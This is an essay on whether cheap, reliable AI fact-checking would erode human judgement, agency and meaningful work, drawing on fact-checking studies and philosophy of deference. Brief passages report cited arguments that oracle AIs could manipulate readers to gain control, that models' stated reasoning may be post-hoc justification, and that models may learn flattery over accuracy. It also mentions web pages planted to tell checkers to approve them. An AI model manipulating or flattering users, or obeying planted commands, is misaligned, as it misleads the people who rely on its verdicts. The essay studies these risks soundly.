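# Human agency and meaningful work if AI systems automatically verify information

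## The worry about asking and obeying, and the terms it needs

Here, "automatic checking" and "verification" both mean that a machine judges whether a claim is supported and no person examines the evidence. Machines have checked sums and spelling for decades, and more recently they have begun to check claims in ordinary language on almost any subject. Some people worry about what would be left for humans to do if such checking became inexpensive and dependable.

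A voter might read on the social network X that her city has cut its fire service by a third, and reply to the post to ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether this is true. An answer usually appears within seconds. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 queries of this kind from January and February 2026. They also cite a count of about 1.56 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, over eight months of 2025. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers they studied named a source or gave a link. The voter would therefore probably get a verdict with no source to check, and she may sign a petition or change her vote because of it.

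Suppose the verdicts were nearly always right, and she could get them just as quickly about her doctor's advice, her employment contract and the safety of the bridge she drives over. The worry is that she would have nothing left to do but ask the machine questions and do what it says.

Henderson, in *There is no oracle*, gives a popular version of the complaint. He describes online debates in which one side reports an AI system's answer and treats the matter as settled. He also recalls a CNN commentator who posted a false list, taken from ChatGPT, of presidents who had pardoned close relations. When people challenged her, she told them to take it up with ChatGPT. Henderson's model is Socrates, who heard that the oracle at Delphi had called him the wisest of men and tried to find a counterexample. Most of Henderson's case rests on the machines being unreliable, and that part would no longer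 hold if they improved. He also makes a more difficult claim, and the one worth examining, that we shouldn't want machines to do our inquiring for us even if they could, but he says little in support of it.

### Five steps

Put in a form that evidence could count against, the worry is a chain of five claims.

1. Automatic checking becomes cheap, general and reliable.
2. People stop checking claims for themselves.
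3. They lose the ability to check, or never acquire it.
4. The roles that people were supposed to keep (overseeing the machines, inventing things, making decisions) pass to machines too.
5. People lose influence over what happens, and many of them lose a source of meaning.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Checking might become excellent for dates and arithmetic but stay poor for motives or forecasts, in which case "general" is false and people would still do much of the checking. Usage figures can overstate the second step, since someone who asks a machine may still read the source, and some people don't want an answer at all. Wack and Warren used an AI model to code the queries and classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. The third step can fail because people who give up a task sometimes keep the skill, and sometimes lose one they can do without. Few adults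 can work out a square root by hand, and it is hard to name any harm this does. The fourth step requires machines that are good at much more than checking, and institutions willing to hand the work over. The fifth could fail even if all the others came true, if people kept their votes and property and found meaning outside the tasks they had lost.

Someone who gives each step four chances in five, granted the steps before it, should put the whole chain at about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The final outcome is probably more likely than that, because the later steps don't strictly need the earlier ones. A firm might hand its decisions to machines because they are cheaper, even if its staff are still able to check. The second step could also happen without anyone becoming lazy. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper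 from Google's AI researchers, suggests that AI systems may produce so much information, of such complexity, that individuals can no longer verify it unaided. People would then have to rely on the machine to verify it, whatever their habits or abilities.

### Oracles

The AI safety literature calls the machine in this story an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined oracles as a safety measure. They saw no strong reason to think that human-level intelligence is a ceiling, and a machine far above it would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they looked at oracles as a narrower approach. They reviewed and criticised various methods of controlling an oracle, and concluded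 that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) argue in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions, would have a motive to gain more control over the world and could pursue that control by manipulating the people who read their answers.

That danger requires a machine with aims of its own, but the worry about asking and obeying would arise even with an oracle that had no aims and never misled anyone. The two problems are connected, because restricting a machine to answering questions protects people only to the extent that they judge each answer before acting on it. If they do whatever the answers imply, it matters little that the machine can't act. The form of the answer also matters, since a system that can return only "supported", "unsupported" or "unclear" has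 less room to sway readers than one that writes persuasive paragraphs.

Many current AI systems already do more than answer questions. Marchal and colleagues describe systems that browse the web, carry out multi-step tasks and act for their users with limited input. If people would lose their place even to an oracle, which only answers questions, their position would presumably be worse with machines that also act.

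### Checking and producing, believing and obeying

Somebody must make a claim before anyone can check it. An engineer who asks whether a beam will carry a load has already designed the beam or picked it from a catalogue. Checking is often much easier than producing. A computer may need weeks to find the two prime factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator that has enough digits can confirm the result by multiplying them. A machine could therefore be excellent at checking and mediocre at designing, so the first step of the argument does not guarantee the fourth. But this distinction gives limited protection, because once checking is fast and takes little computing, a second program can propose ten thousand beams and the checker can reject the ones that fail. Where this works, the two programs together do the work of a designer.

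The other distinction is between believing a verdict and obeying an instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates theoretical authority from practical authority. A theoretical authority's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directive is a reason to act. A machine that only checks claims has, at most, theoretical authority. A patient who learns from it that a drug lowers the risk of stroke has not been told to take the drug. She still has to decide whether to take it, given the side effects and how much she minds them. To do so she needs practical reason, which Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe in *Practical Reason* as the general human capacity for settling, through reflection, what one is to do.

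So the phrase "asking and obeying" includes a jump from belief to action. The jump is easy to miss because the machine will answer the patient's questions "does it lower the risk?" and "should I take it?" in the same format and with the same assurance.

### Relying on others for knowledge

Deference means accepting a source's verdict because the source gave it, without weighing the evidence oneself. It needn't be foolish. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people come to defer to chatbots, notes that many people regularly let a calculator do their sums, and it ties legitimate authority of this kind to a sufficient understanding of what the technology does and cannot do. People can easily meet that condition for a calculator, but it is less obvious that anyone could meet it for a machine that checks everything.

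Deference to people is much older, and the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody can do without it. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had no evidence for either. He said he had struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he might never be able to get the evidence for relativity. He did have good reasons to believe that other people had good reasons for these beliefs. In the case of relativity, his reasons supported only the view that physicists know what they are talking about, and didn't make the case for the theory any stronger.

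Hardwig concluded from this that if the expert's judgement is better than mine, and I can't assess her evidence, then "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layman may raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether an objection is any good. Someone who tried to be independent in everything would end up with crude, untested and therefore less rational beliefs. This is a serious reply to Henderson, who wants each of us to use our rational faculties to the fullest. Socrates questioned people about wisdom, where he could follow the answers, but he would have had more trouble questioning them about particle physics.

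Scientists also have to rely on one another. Hardwig's example is a physics article from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment, and five regional groups then divided the analysis. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was produced. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such a result. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

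Even if dependence on experts is this old and this deep, I think a checking machine is only partly like another expert, because of what Hardwig's layman can still do.

### What a single general checker would change

Hardwig's layman can compare experts. If his doctor sends him to a cardiologist, he can ask other physicians about her. Hardwig admits that this only extends the layman's reliance on experts, but it catches some bad ones. When the experts disagree, he also learns that he should perhaps suspend belief. If one AI system checks everything, he has no comparable source to ask. Several systems would help only if their errors were independent, and Marchal and colleagues warn that systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives may converge in how they frame problems and weigh evidence.

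The speed and price of a verdict affect which claims people defer on. Consulting an expert means paying a fee or waiting a fortnight, so people save it for things that matter and work out the rest themselves. When a verdict is free and takes seconds, it becomes worth having on matters nobody would have taken to an expert, such as whether a friend has remembered a film correctly or whether a rumour is plausible. People may get most of their practice at judging claims from these small questions.

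With an AI system, there is also no person to question. For Hardwig, one important ground for refusing to defer to an expert is doubt about her motives, since she may have a stake in the outcome or be covering for a colleague. With a machine, the motives to doubt are those of the company that built it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, by which people notice that an expert has reached the limits of her knowledge. A user can ask the machine for its reasons, but according to Marchal and colleagues, the reasoning that current models write out may be a plausible justification for an answer that was already fixed.

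An AI checker has some advantages over a human expert. Its makers can test it on thousands of claims with known answers, far more than a cardiologist would agree to be tested on, and Lange grants that some narrow systems don't tire and give more reproducible results. A checker could also put laypeople in a stronger position when they deal with human experts. Marchal and colleagues imagine one that sits in on a consultation with a doctor or lawyer, translates the jargon, looks for conflicts of interest and suggests questions to ask. This would shift some of the client's dependence from the professional to the checker.

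How much to defer is a matter of dispute even when a source is plainly better than its user. On the view that Lange calls AI preemptionism, the machine's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is from track record: if the machine is right more often than you are, mixing your judgement into its verdict will tend to make the result worse. Lange rejects this and wants the verdict to count as one weighty reason among others. His user defers by default, and holds back when

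- the claim lies outside the field in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This seems right as advice, but it is hard to follow, because a user can notice these conditions only if she has some knowledge of the field or a second source. If the third step of the worry is correct, she would lose that knowledge, and with a single general checker she would have no second source. She would then defer every time, as the preemptionist recommends, while believing that she was still ready to use her own judgement.

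### Agency and meaningful work

Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and judgements and to affect what happens by acting on them. A person can lose either part without losing the other. A minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends has large effects on the world but forms none of the judgements behind them. A well-read citizen whom no institution listens to forms her own judgements but can't change much by acting on them. Marchal and colleagues make a similar distinction within epistemic agency, which they define as the ability to bring about changes in knowledge or belief in pursuit of a goal. Its narrow sense covers reflecting on and questioning one's own beliefs, while its broad sense includes adding to what a community knows and shaping how that community judges evidence. The second and third steps of the argument mainly threaten people's ability to form judgements, and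 the fourth and fifth mainly threaten the effect those judgements have.

Meaningful work is work that people have reason to value beyond the pay, such as for its achievement, skill, purpose or service to others. This is a stricter test than enjoyment, but an auditor who finds most of her days dull can still meet it by catching fraud that would have emptied a pension fund. Checking is much of the job for auditors, copy editors and building inspectors, so the first step of the argument would affect their work before it affected anyone's influence over the state.

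Either of the two losses in the fifth step can also happen without the other. A violin maker may have deeply meaningful work and no say in how her country is run, while someone who lives off shares may have political influence without working. Research on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, deals mainly with influence. Evidence that people will keep their influence would not show that they will also keep meaningful work.

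## How automatic checking works and what it can settle

The argument about asking and obeying starts from the premise that checking is cheap, general and reliable. Present systems are cheap, but they do far better on some claims than others. Following one post through a checker helps show why. Suppose the voter reads on X: "The mayor has cut our fire service by a third to pay for his stadium."

### From a post to a verdict

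The sentence makes at least three claims: the fire service has shrunk by a third, the mayor made the cut, and the money went to the stadium. Any one of these could be false while the others are true, so the checker first separates them. It then searches for evidence about each claim, assesses whether the passages it finds support the claim, and combines the results into a verdict.

In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) describe RealTiCheck, a system they built to do the searching, judging and combining for news less than a day old. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handles small, well-defined tasks, and web searches supply the facts. *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, a university press release reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, gives the steps. The model writes five questions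 that challenge the claim, an approach the developers found worked better. For a claim about the fire service, one question might be "Did the fire budget go up this year?" The program fetches the top ten results for each question from news sources the user has chosen, cuts them into pieces and looks for evidence in each piece.

RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on benchmarks, which are collections of claims with known answers. An F1 score combines precision (the share of the system's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of real positives it finds), and is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages this score over the possible verdicts, so a system can't do well by always giving the most common one. When the developers used only relevant documents from mainstream news, macro-F1 rose by 19.1%.

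Benchmark claims may be years old, and articles published since may have settled them, so Arya and colleagues also hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims over six days. Each claim came from the previous 24 hours and was judged on the evidence available at the time. The system's results depended on how much of the evidence had to favour a claim before the system called it supported. At a threshold of 75%, precision was 0.88, so the professionals disagreed with about one in eight of its "supported" verdicts. At 25%, the F1 score for supported claims was 0.83. A simple majority vote across the evidence often did worse than an adjustable threshold.

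The tool's F1 score was 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous. According to the press release, the tool agreed with the fact-checkers 87% of the time, which looks like a loose version of this figure. But F1 isn't a rate of agreement, and this score excludes the claims that divided the fact-checkers, which were presumably harder. Kumar is more careful about what a verdict means: "We are not saying that the claims are true or false." The voter would learn whether news sources she trusts contain evidence for the post.

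### Where the errors come in

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judging model to return the verdict "supported" only if the passages establish the whole claim. An article confirming that two fire stations closed would only partly support a claim of a one-third cut. If good evidence points both ways, the model must show the conflict, and it must not let ten copies of one news story outweigh a single contrary report. It must also ignore any commands in the passages, since anyone could publish a web page that tells checkers to approve it. In one version, the system asks the same question five times with the passages in a different order each time, presumably because the order can change the answer.

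Even the best systems fairly often misjudge whether a document supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their company's checker on 29,320 claims, each paired with a source document. It reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best on the public leaderboard in November 2026. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so random guessing would score 50%. The checker was therefore wrong about one time in five even when given the right document, though some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

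An automatic checker usually isn't given the right document and has to search for evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on four sets of claims. When they replaced the search results with passages chosen by human annotators, the language models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. Bad evidence can also make a model less accurate than it would be with no evidence. On a set of social-media posts about climate, the larger of two Llama language models scored 19.4 points lower with search results than with the claim alone. The Llama models date from 2024, but in one test a leading commercial model also scored lower with retrieved evidence than without it.

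That result partly reflects a flaw in the test. A simple word-counting program that never saw any evidence got about 60% of the climate posts right, so their wording must give away some of the answers. A system that did well on one subject could also do poorly on another. SANCTUARY, for example, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on scientific claims written by experts and 0.31 on the climate posts. The voter's question is also difficult because the figures she needs may be in a council budget that no newspaper has covered.

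Price is a smaller obstacle to automatic checking. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reached 76.4% accuracy on a standard set of real-world claims with a model small enough to run cheaply. The system plans its searches, summarises what it finds and searches again if the evidence is insufficient.

### An overnight batch and a fake airport

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) is the most enthusiastic recent account of automatic checking. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, tuned an AI agent on a couple of hundred examples, then left it to check 82 new photos from X overnight. One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would not go on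 sale until June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years.

Caulfield calls the 82 checks "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely automated process. But he judged the results himself and gives no error rate. His software could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that check by hand to a couple of the results. He also says the output still needs human validation.

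A year and a half earlier, researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab did count errors. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), they examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the war. An AI-generated video that supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins had drawn 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before other users attached a correction to the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv airport. Replies to similar questions contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute, and some placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

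For another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing, Grok relied on accurate reports from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek. Those reports supported the claim that Iran had struck Israel, but not the claim that the footage showed a strike. Under the strict rules for judging passages, they would have counted as partial support at best. Grok was more careful about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and consistently said in over 170 replies that it couldn't verify the story.

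Caulfield's agent could run all night, whereas Grok answers in seconds, and models improved a great deal between the two tests. These differences explain some of the contrast, but probably not all of it. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began questioning Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, but doesn't report how many questions it asked. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its public website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. Full Fact's articles were presumably online by then, so the website could have drawn on them.

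That timing matters because several chatbots corrected themselves only after a human fact-check appeared. Grok's replies about the airport also improved once it could cite the correction, which it did 67 times. In these cases, much of what looks like machine judgement is fast retrieval of judgements people had already made. Caulfield acknowledges that this is true of many of his 82 results, and fairly adds that most human fact-checking is rehashing too. The Xbox example shows that an agent can also do original work when the records it needs are online.

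### Designs for checking everything

The correction under the airport video was a community note. On X, users can write a note to add context to a post, and the platform shows it to everyone if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots have recently begun to write notes too, and their notes need the same human approval. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses community notes as the model for the first of five tools in its *Design Sketches* (2025).

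| Tool | What it would do | Forethought's cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Add context to misleading content anywhere on the web | $0.01 to $0.10 per post |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark loaded language, unsupported claims and misused citations | At least $1, perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, per hour of reading |
| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their past facts, forecasts and promises | Cents to hundreds of dollars per person assessed |
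| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation | None given |
| Provenance tracing | Show the chain of sources, data and inferences behind a claim | None given |

The first estimate assumes that an AI system produces about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to think about a post and draft a note. If that costs ten cents and 10,000 people read the post, the cost is a thousandth of a cent per reader. Rhetoric highlighting costs more because it examines every sentence. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, that takes three million tokens. Checking therefore costs least per reader when many people read the same text. The cost of checking a private document, such as the voter's employment contract, can't be spread across many readers, but a few dollars is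 still less than most lawyers charge.

Forethought would also have AI classifiers predict which notes readers will find helpful, so that a note can appear before anyone has voted on it. Readers' reactions would then correct the predictions. This is sensible if the aim is to give people context they will accept. But because the classifier learns what people across the spectrum find helpful, it could rate a true note as unhelpful if one camp resents it.

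Of the sketched tools, provenance tracing would do the most to keep people using their own judgement. Software would break documents into single claims, follow each citation back to its source, and flag cases where two articles cite each other and neither has any data. A reader who tapped on "cut by a third" might find that forty articles all go back to one union leaflet, which she could then judge for herself.

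Some proponents want to build this into a "full epistemic stack", a layered set of shared tools and formats. The bottom layer would record observations and where they came from. Above it, one map would show which claims rest on which evidence, and another who has disputed them and why. Judgements of trust would come last and could differ between users. Proponents accept that most people would rarely look at these records, but hope that writers will take more care if they know that anyone, or anyone's AI assistant, could.

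Proponents claim that the power of such a system comes from the process rather than the AI. A model may invent a source, but anyone who follows the link will find nothing there. This is a good reply to the complaint that AI systems can't be trusted, because the process requires less trust in them. But the reply depends on someone following the links, and the second step of the worry is that people stop doing so. If other AI systems follow the links instead, their errors matter again. Forethought warns that errors can accumulate when models work on the output of other models. If each step in a chain of five is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time.

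### What settles a claim

All these designs assume that something can settle the question. What that is varies, even within an argument about one fire service.

- **Formal proof.** "With 60 firefighters on 42 hours a week, the city can't keep 20 on duty round the clock."
- **Record.** "The council voted in March to close two stations."
- **Measurement.** "Engines now take nine minutes to reach the harbour."
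- **Later outcome.** "More people will die in fires next year."
- **Contested interpretation.** "The mayor has gutted the fire service."
- **Value.** "The city should have kept the stations and dropped the stadium."

The claim about the rota follows from arithmetic. Keeping twenty people on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 3,360 hours of work, and 60 firefighters supply only 2,520. Mathematicians can have a machine check far longer arguments if they write them as formal proofs, in an artificial language that leaves nothing ambiguous. A proof checker contains a short list of permitted moves. One of them allows a proof to go from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The program compares every step with the list and rejects the whole proof if a single step doesn't match, whether the proof comes from a professor or from an AI system that guesses wildly. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the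 part that compares steps is small enough for experts to read through, and programmers have written independent versions that can check the same proofs.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone types it in and leaves out "positive". Then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a solution, and the checker will certify a proof that the statement is false. The checker is correct about the statement it was given, but Fermat's theorem is still true. It is more dangerous to type in conditions that contradict each other. Nothing can satisfy them, so a proof that "everything satisfying them is safe" will pass even though it establishes nothing about the world. Another program can look for such mistakes, but it would need information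 about what the author meant, which the proof doesn't contain.

Engineering has the same gap between a statement and the world it describes. A proof that a bridge will carry its load is about equations, and somebody has to check whether the actual steel matches them.

Present systems are best at checking claims about records, because a machine can search more archives in a night than a person can in a year. But it can't search records that nobody put online, and it may be slow to detect a forgery. Checking a measurement requires an observation by a person or a device, which reasoning can't replace. For example, a program can work out the fire engines' time to the harbour with no person involved, but only if the engines log their positions.

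Nobody can verify a forecast of, say, next year's fire deaths when it is made, but a checker can look at the forecaster's record, as in Forethought's reliability tracking. If events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, people have a reason to listen to her.

Whether a fire service has been "gutted" is a matter of interpretation. Less obviously, so is whether it has been "cut by a third", because staff, stations and spending after inflation may have fallen by quite different amounts. A checker can find all three figures, but choosing the one that matters requires a judgement about what a fire service is for. Political fact-checkers make such judgements daily. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of whether 15 language models could reproduce the American site PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, on a six-label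 scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models struggled, but did better when given evidence that people had selected. They may have struggled partly because the line between neighbouring labels is an editorial choice.

A true claim can also mislead. UCL's *New tool spots and evaluates nutrition misinformation’s potential for harm* describes software that rates diet advice green, amber or red according to its accuracy, what it omits and how it frames the rest. Its makers calibrated it against the judgement of nearly 60 specialists. This rating is probably more useful than a verdict of true or false, but the software still applies the specialists' view of which omissions are dangerous.

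The last claim on the list is about what the city should have done. A checker can correct factual errors on both sides, but people may still disagree. A result of "unsupported" would wrongly treat the claim as purely factual.

### Who supplies the right answers

To train and score a checker, developers need correct answers, known as ground truth. A proof checker supplies its own ground truth, but for most other claims people supply the answers, and they disagree. Statisticians measure agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Usmanova and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.33 for the evidence labels in one widely used climate dataset. In their own study, two people relabelled a sample of errors, with a kappa of 0.55. The researchers therefore treat differences of less than about five points between systems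 as noise.

A score on such a test measures agreement with the people who wrote the answers. If a checker became more accurate than they are, its correct answers would count as mistakes wherever theirs were wrong, and any error it shared with them would count as a success. Recent news is harder to test on because the evidence can change. Arya's fact-checkers and RealTiCheck both worked from a single day's evidence, and both could be proved wrong by the end of the week.

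For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust, or marking the claim as controversial. Marking the claim is honest but leaves the question open. If users name their sources, the voter and her neighbour may name different newspapers and get opposite verdicts on the same post, even though the software is working as designed.

The shortage of right answers also affects how fast AI improves. Developers train models partly by having them attempt a problem many times, scoring each attempt automatically and reinforcing what scored well. A program can score a proof or a piece of code in seconds. An economic policy may take ten years to show its effects, and then economists argue about what caused them. Some philosophical arguments may never get a score. An objection to plans like Forethought's is that AI will therefore improve quickly at mathematics and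 coding but very little at economics, long-range strategy or philosophy. If so, someone who asked a model whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable would still not get an answer she could rely on. Because human approval is quick feedback, models may also learn to flatter and sound plausible faster than they learn to be right about questions that take a long time to check.

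The objection seems right about the direction of the gap, but the gap's size is uncertain. Even in slow fields, much checking is quick, such as finding out whether a cited study exists and contains the number attributed to it. By Caulfield's account, his agent also did well at tracing photographs, which isn't mathematics. Some researchers expect models to get better at estimating their own uncertainty, which would help on every subject. But if the objection holds even roughly, the word "general" is the least defensible part of the first step. The machine would settle the questions that were already easiest to settle, leaving people with those they have always disagreed about.

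### Why a good checker can be wrong in most of its warnings

Even for claims that records can settle, the reliability of a warning depends on how many of the claims are false. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker that catches 90% of the false ones flags 45 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 true claims, that adds 47 or 48 more, so fewer than half of its roughly 92 flags are correct. The checker is right much more often when it doesn't flag a claim, since only 5 of the roughly 907 unflagged claims are false.

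The same checker's flags are more often correct when more of the claims are false. If 500 of the 1,000 claims are false, it raises 475 flags, and about 95% of them are correct. If only 5 are false, about 8% of its flags are correct. Photographs that look odd enough for a fact-checker to collect are probably close to the first case. A tool that annotates everything people read would be closer to the second, and it would have to be far more accurate than a specialist's tool before readers could trust its warnings without checking them.

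One remedy is to require two checkers to agree, as Hobbs and Hinson do before their system counts a contradiction. With 50 false claims in 1,000, a second checker with the same error rates would confirm about 40 of the 45 correct flags and only 2 or 3 of the mistaken ones. But about 10 false claims would go unflagged instead of 5. These figures hold only if the two checkers' errors are independent, which Marchal and colleagues give reason to doubt.

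The other remedy is to have people review the flagged claims. A small newsroom can manage 92 of them, but not a thousand. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports on AI tools that find claims worth checking and leave the verifying to people. Of 15 Arab organisations that answered a survey, 13 said the tools significantly sped up their work. Twelve could check politicians' speeches live, seven of them for the first time. The fact-checkers lost access to the tools after Google cut its funding in 2025.

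## Why people defer to a reliable checker

In the second step of the worry, people stop checking claims for themselves. This can be reasonable, though it is sometimes laziness. If a checker is good enough, a user who wants to be right as often as possible should accept nearly all its verdicts, and one who values her time should rarely examine them.

### What overriding does to accuracy

Take claims that are either true or false, and a user who overrides a share x of the checker's verdicts, meaning that she decides to go against them. If she is right in a share p of her overrides, she turns xp of the verdicts from wrong to right and x(1 − p) from right to wrong. Her accuracy therefore differs from the checker's by

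x(2p − 1).

This is positive only if p is above one half, so most of her overrides have to be right.

A person who overrides some of a checker's verdicts will be more accurate than the checker only if more than half of her overrides are right. That is hard when the checker makes few mistakes. Suppose it is right 99% of the time and she overrides 5% of its verdicts. In 100 verdicts, the checker makes one mistake on average and she makes five overrides, so at most one override in five can be right. Even if she catches the mistake, her other four overrides replace correct verdicts with wrong ones, and accuracy falls from 99% to 96%. If she chose her overrides at random, it would fall to about 94%.

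The same habit of second-guessing a checker can improve accuracy when the checker is poor and reduce it when the checker is good. Imagine a user who notices half of a checker's mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct verdicts. If the checker gets 200 claims in 1,000 wrong, she corrects 100 of them and rejects 40 correct verdicts, so accuracy rises by six percentage points. If it gets only 10 wrong, she corrects 5 and rejects about 50 correct verdicts, so accuracy falls by about four and a half points because she has far fewer mistakes to correct.

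Even a well-informed person will usually be wrong when she disagrees with a much more reliable checker. Someone who is right about 80% of claims, and whose mistakes are independent of the checker's, will be right in only about 4% of her disagreements with a checker that is right 99% of the time. To override it sensibly, she needs a reason to think this particular verdict is wrong. A voter who walks past the harbour fire station every morning has such a reason if the checker reports that the station has closed.

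The formula counts all mistakes equally. A user who changes ten correct verdicts about film trivia to wrong ones and corrects one about a drug dose has lowered her accuracy but is probably better off. The formula also assumes that a user who overrides a wrong verdict will get the right answer. If the question is how many firefighters the city employs, she can replace a wrong number with another wrong number.

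### What checking costs

She could look at the evidence before deciding, but that takes time. Let e be the checker's error rate, d the chance that her check catches an error, L the loss she suffers if she acts on one, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays only if

e·d·L > c.

Suppose a person catches half of the errors she looks for, each uncaught error costs her $100, and a check takes a dollar's worth of her time. If the AI checker has an error rate of 5%, checking its verdict saves her $2.50 on average, so it is worth her time. At 1% a check saves only 50 cents, and she does better to accept the verdict. The break-even point is 2%. If an uncaught error would instead cost her $10,000, a check would save $50 on average even at the 1% rate. By this reasoning, she should stop checking most things but keep checking her surgeon's advice.

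Near the break-even point, a small improvement in the checker can almost double the number of errors that get past her. At an error rate of 2.1%, she checks everything, catches half the errors and acts on the remaining 1.05%. If the rate falls to 1.9%, she stops checking and acts on all the errors. She is slightly better off because she no longer has to check, but the extra errors matter if other people bear some of the loss, as they do when she votes.

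Once people stop checking a reliable checker's verdicts, they miss its rare errors. Even a user who kept checking would learn little about how often it is wrong. If she examines 100 verdicts from a checker with a 1% error rate, and has a 50% chance of catching each error, there is about a 60% chance that she finds none. She might then conclude that the checker is never wrong. Once she stops checking, she has no way to notice if the error rate climbs back to 5%, where checking would be worthwhile again.

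Her calculation also leaves out everyone else who reads the same verdict. If 10,000 people each stand to lose $100 from an error, one person's check could be worth thousands of times more to the group than to her, if she tells them what she finds. Each reader can reasonably leave the checking to somebody else. Her calculation leaves out the practice she gets from checking, too, and losing that practice may eventually lower d.

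Both d and c vary from person to person. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), an interview and survey study of software engineering students, describes a student who gave an AI system the parts of a project they had never done before, the database and the server code. The AI began "changing a ton of things at once", the student couldn't tell whether it was on the right track, and the program never worked. A beginner's check is slow and likely to miss the error, so the condition favors deferring in the subjects where the beginner is least able to notice a failure. But these students weren't calmly calculating. Some felt ashamed of relying on AI, and relied on it even more when they got stuck.

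How much effort a check takes also depends on how the machine presents its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce this overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the council minutes, with the relevant line marked, probably helps the voter more than three fluent paragraphs about municipal finance.

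### Over-reliance, under-reliance and justified reliance

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting an AI system's wrong answers and under-reliance as rejecting its right ones, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) does. These definitions are easy to apply in an experiment, where the right answers are known, but less useful for judging a person. Someone who accepts 1,000 verdicts from a checker that is right 99% of the time will accept about ten wrong ones. By this definition she has over-relied about ten times, even though she may have had no better policy.

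Relying on a checker is justified when a person has good reason to think that following its verdict will serve them better than using their own judgement or checking further. Justified reliance can still lead to a mistake. Reliance stops being justified when the person ignores contrary evidence, or when an easy check would have caught a serious error.

Automation bias is the form of over-reliance that psychologists have studied most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the voter would if the checker told her that a closed station was open. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, for example by assuming an unmarked post is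 true.

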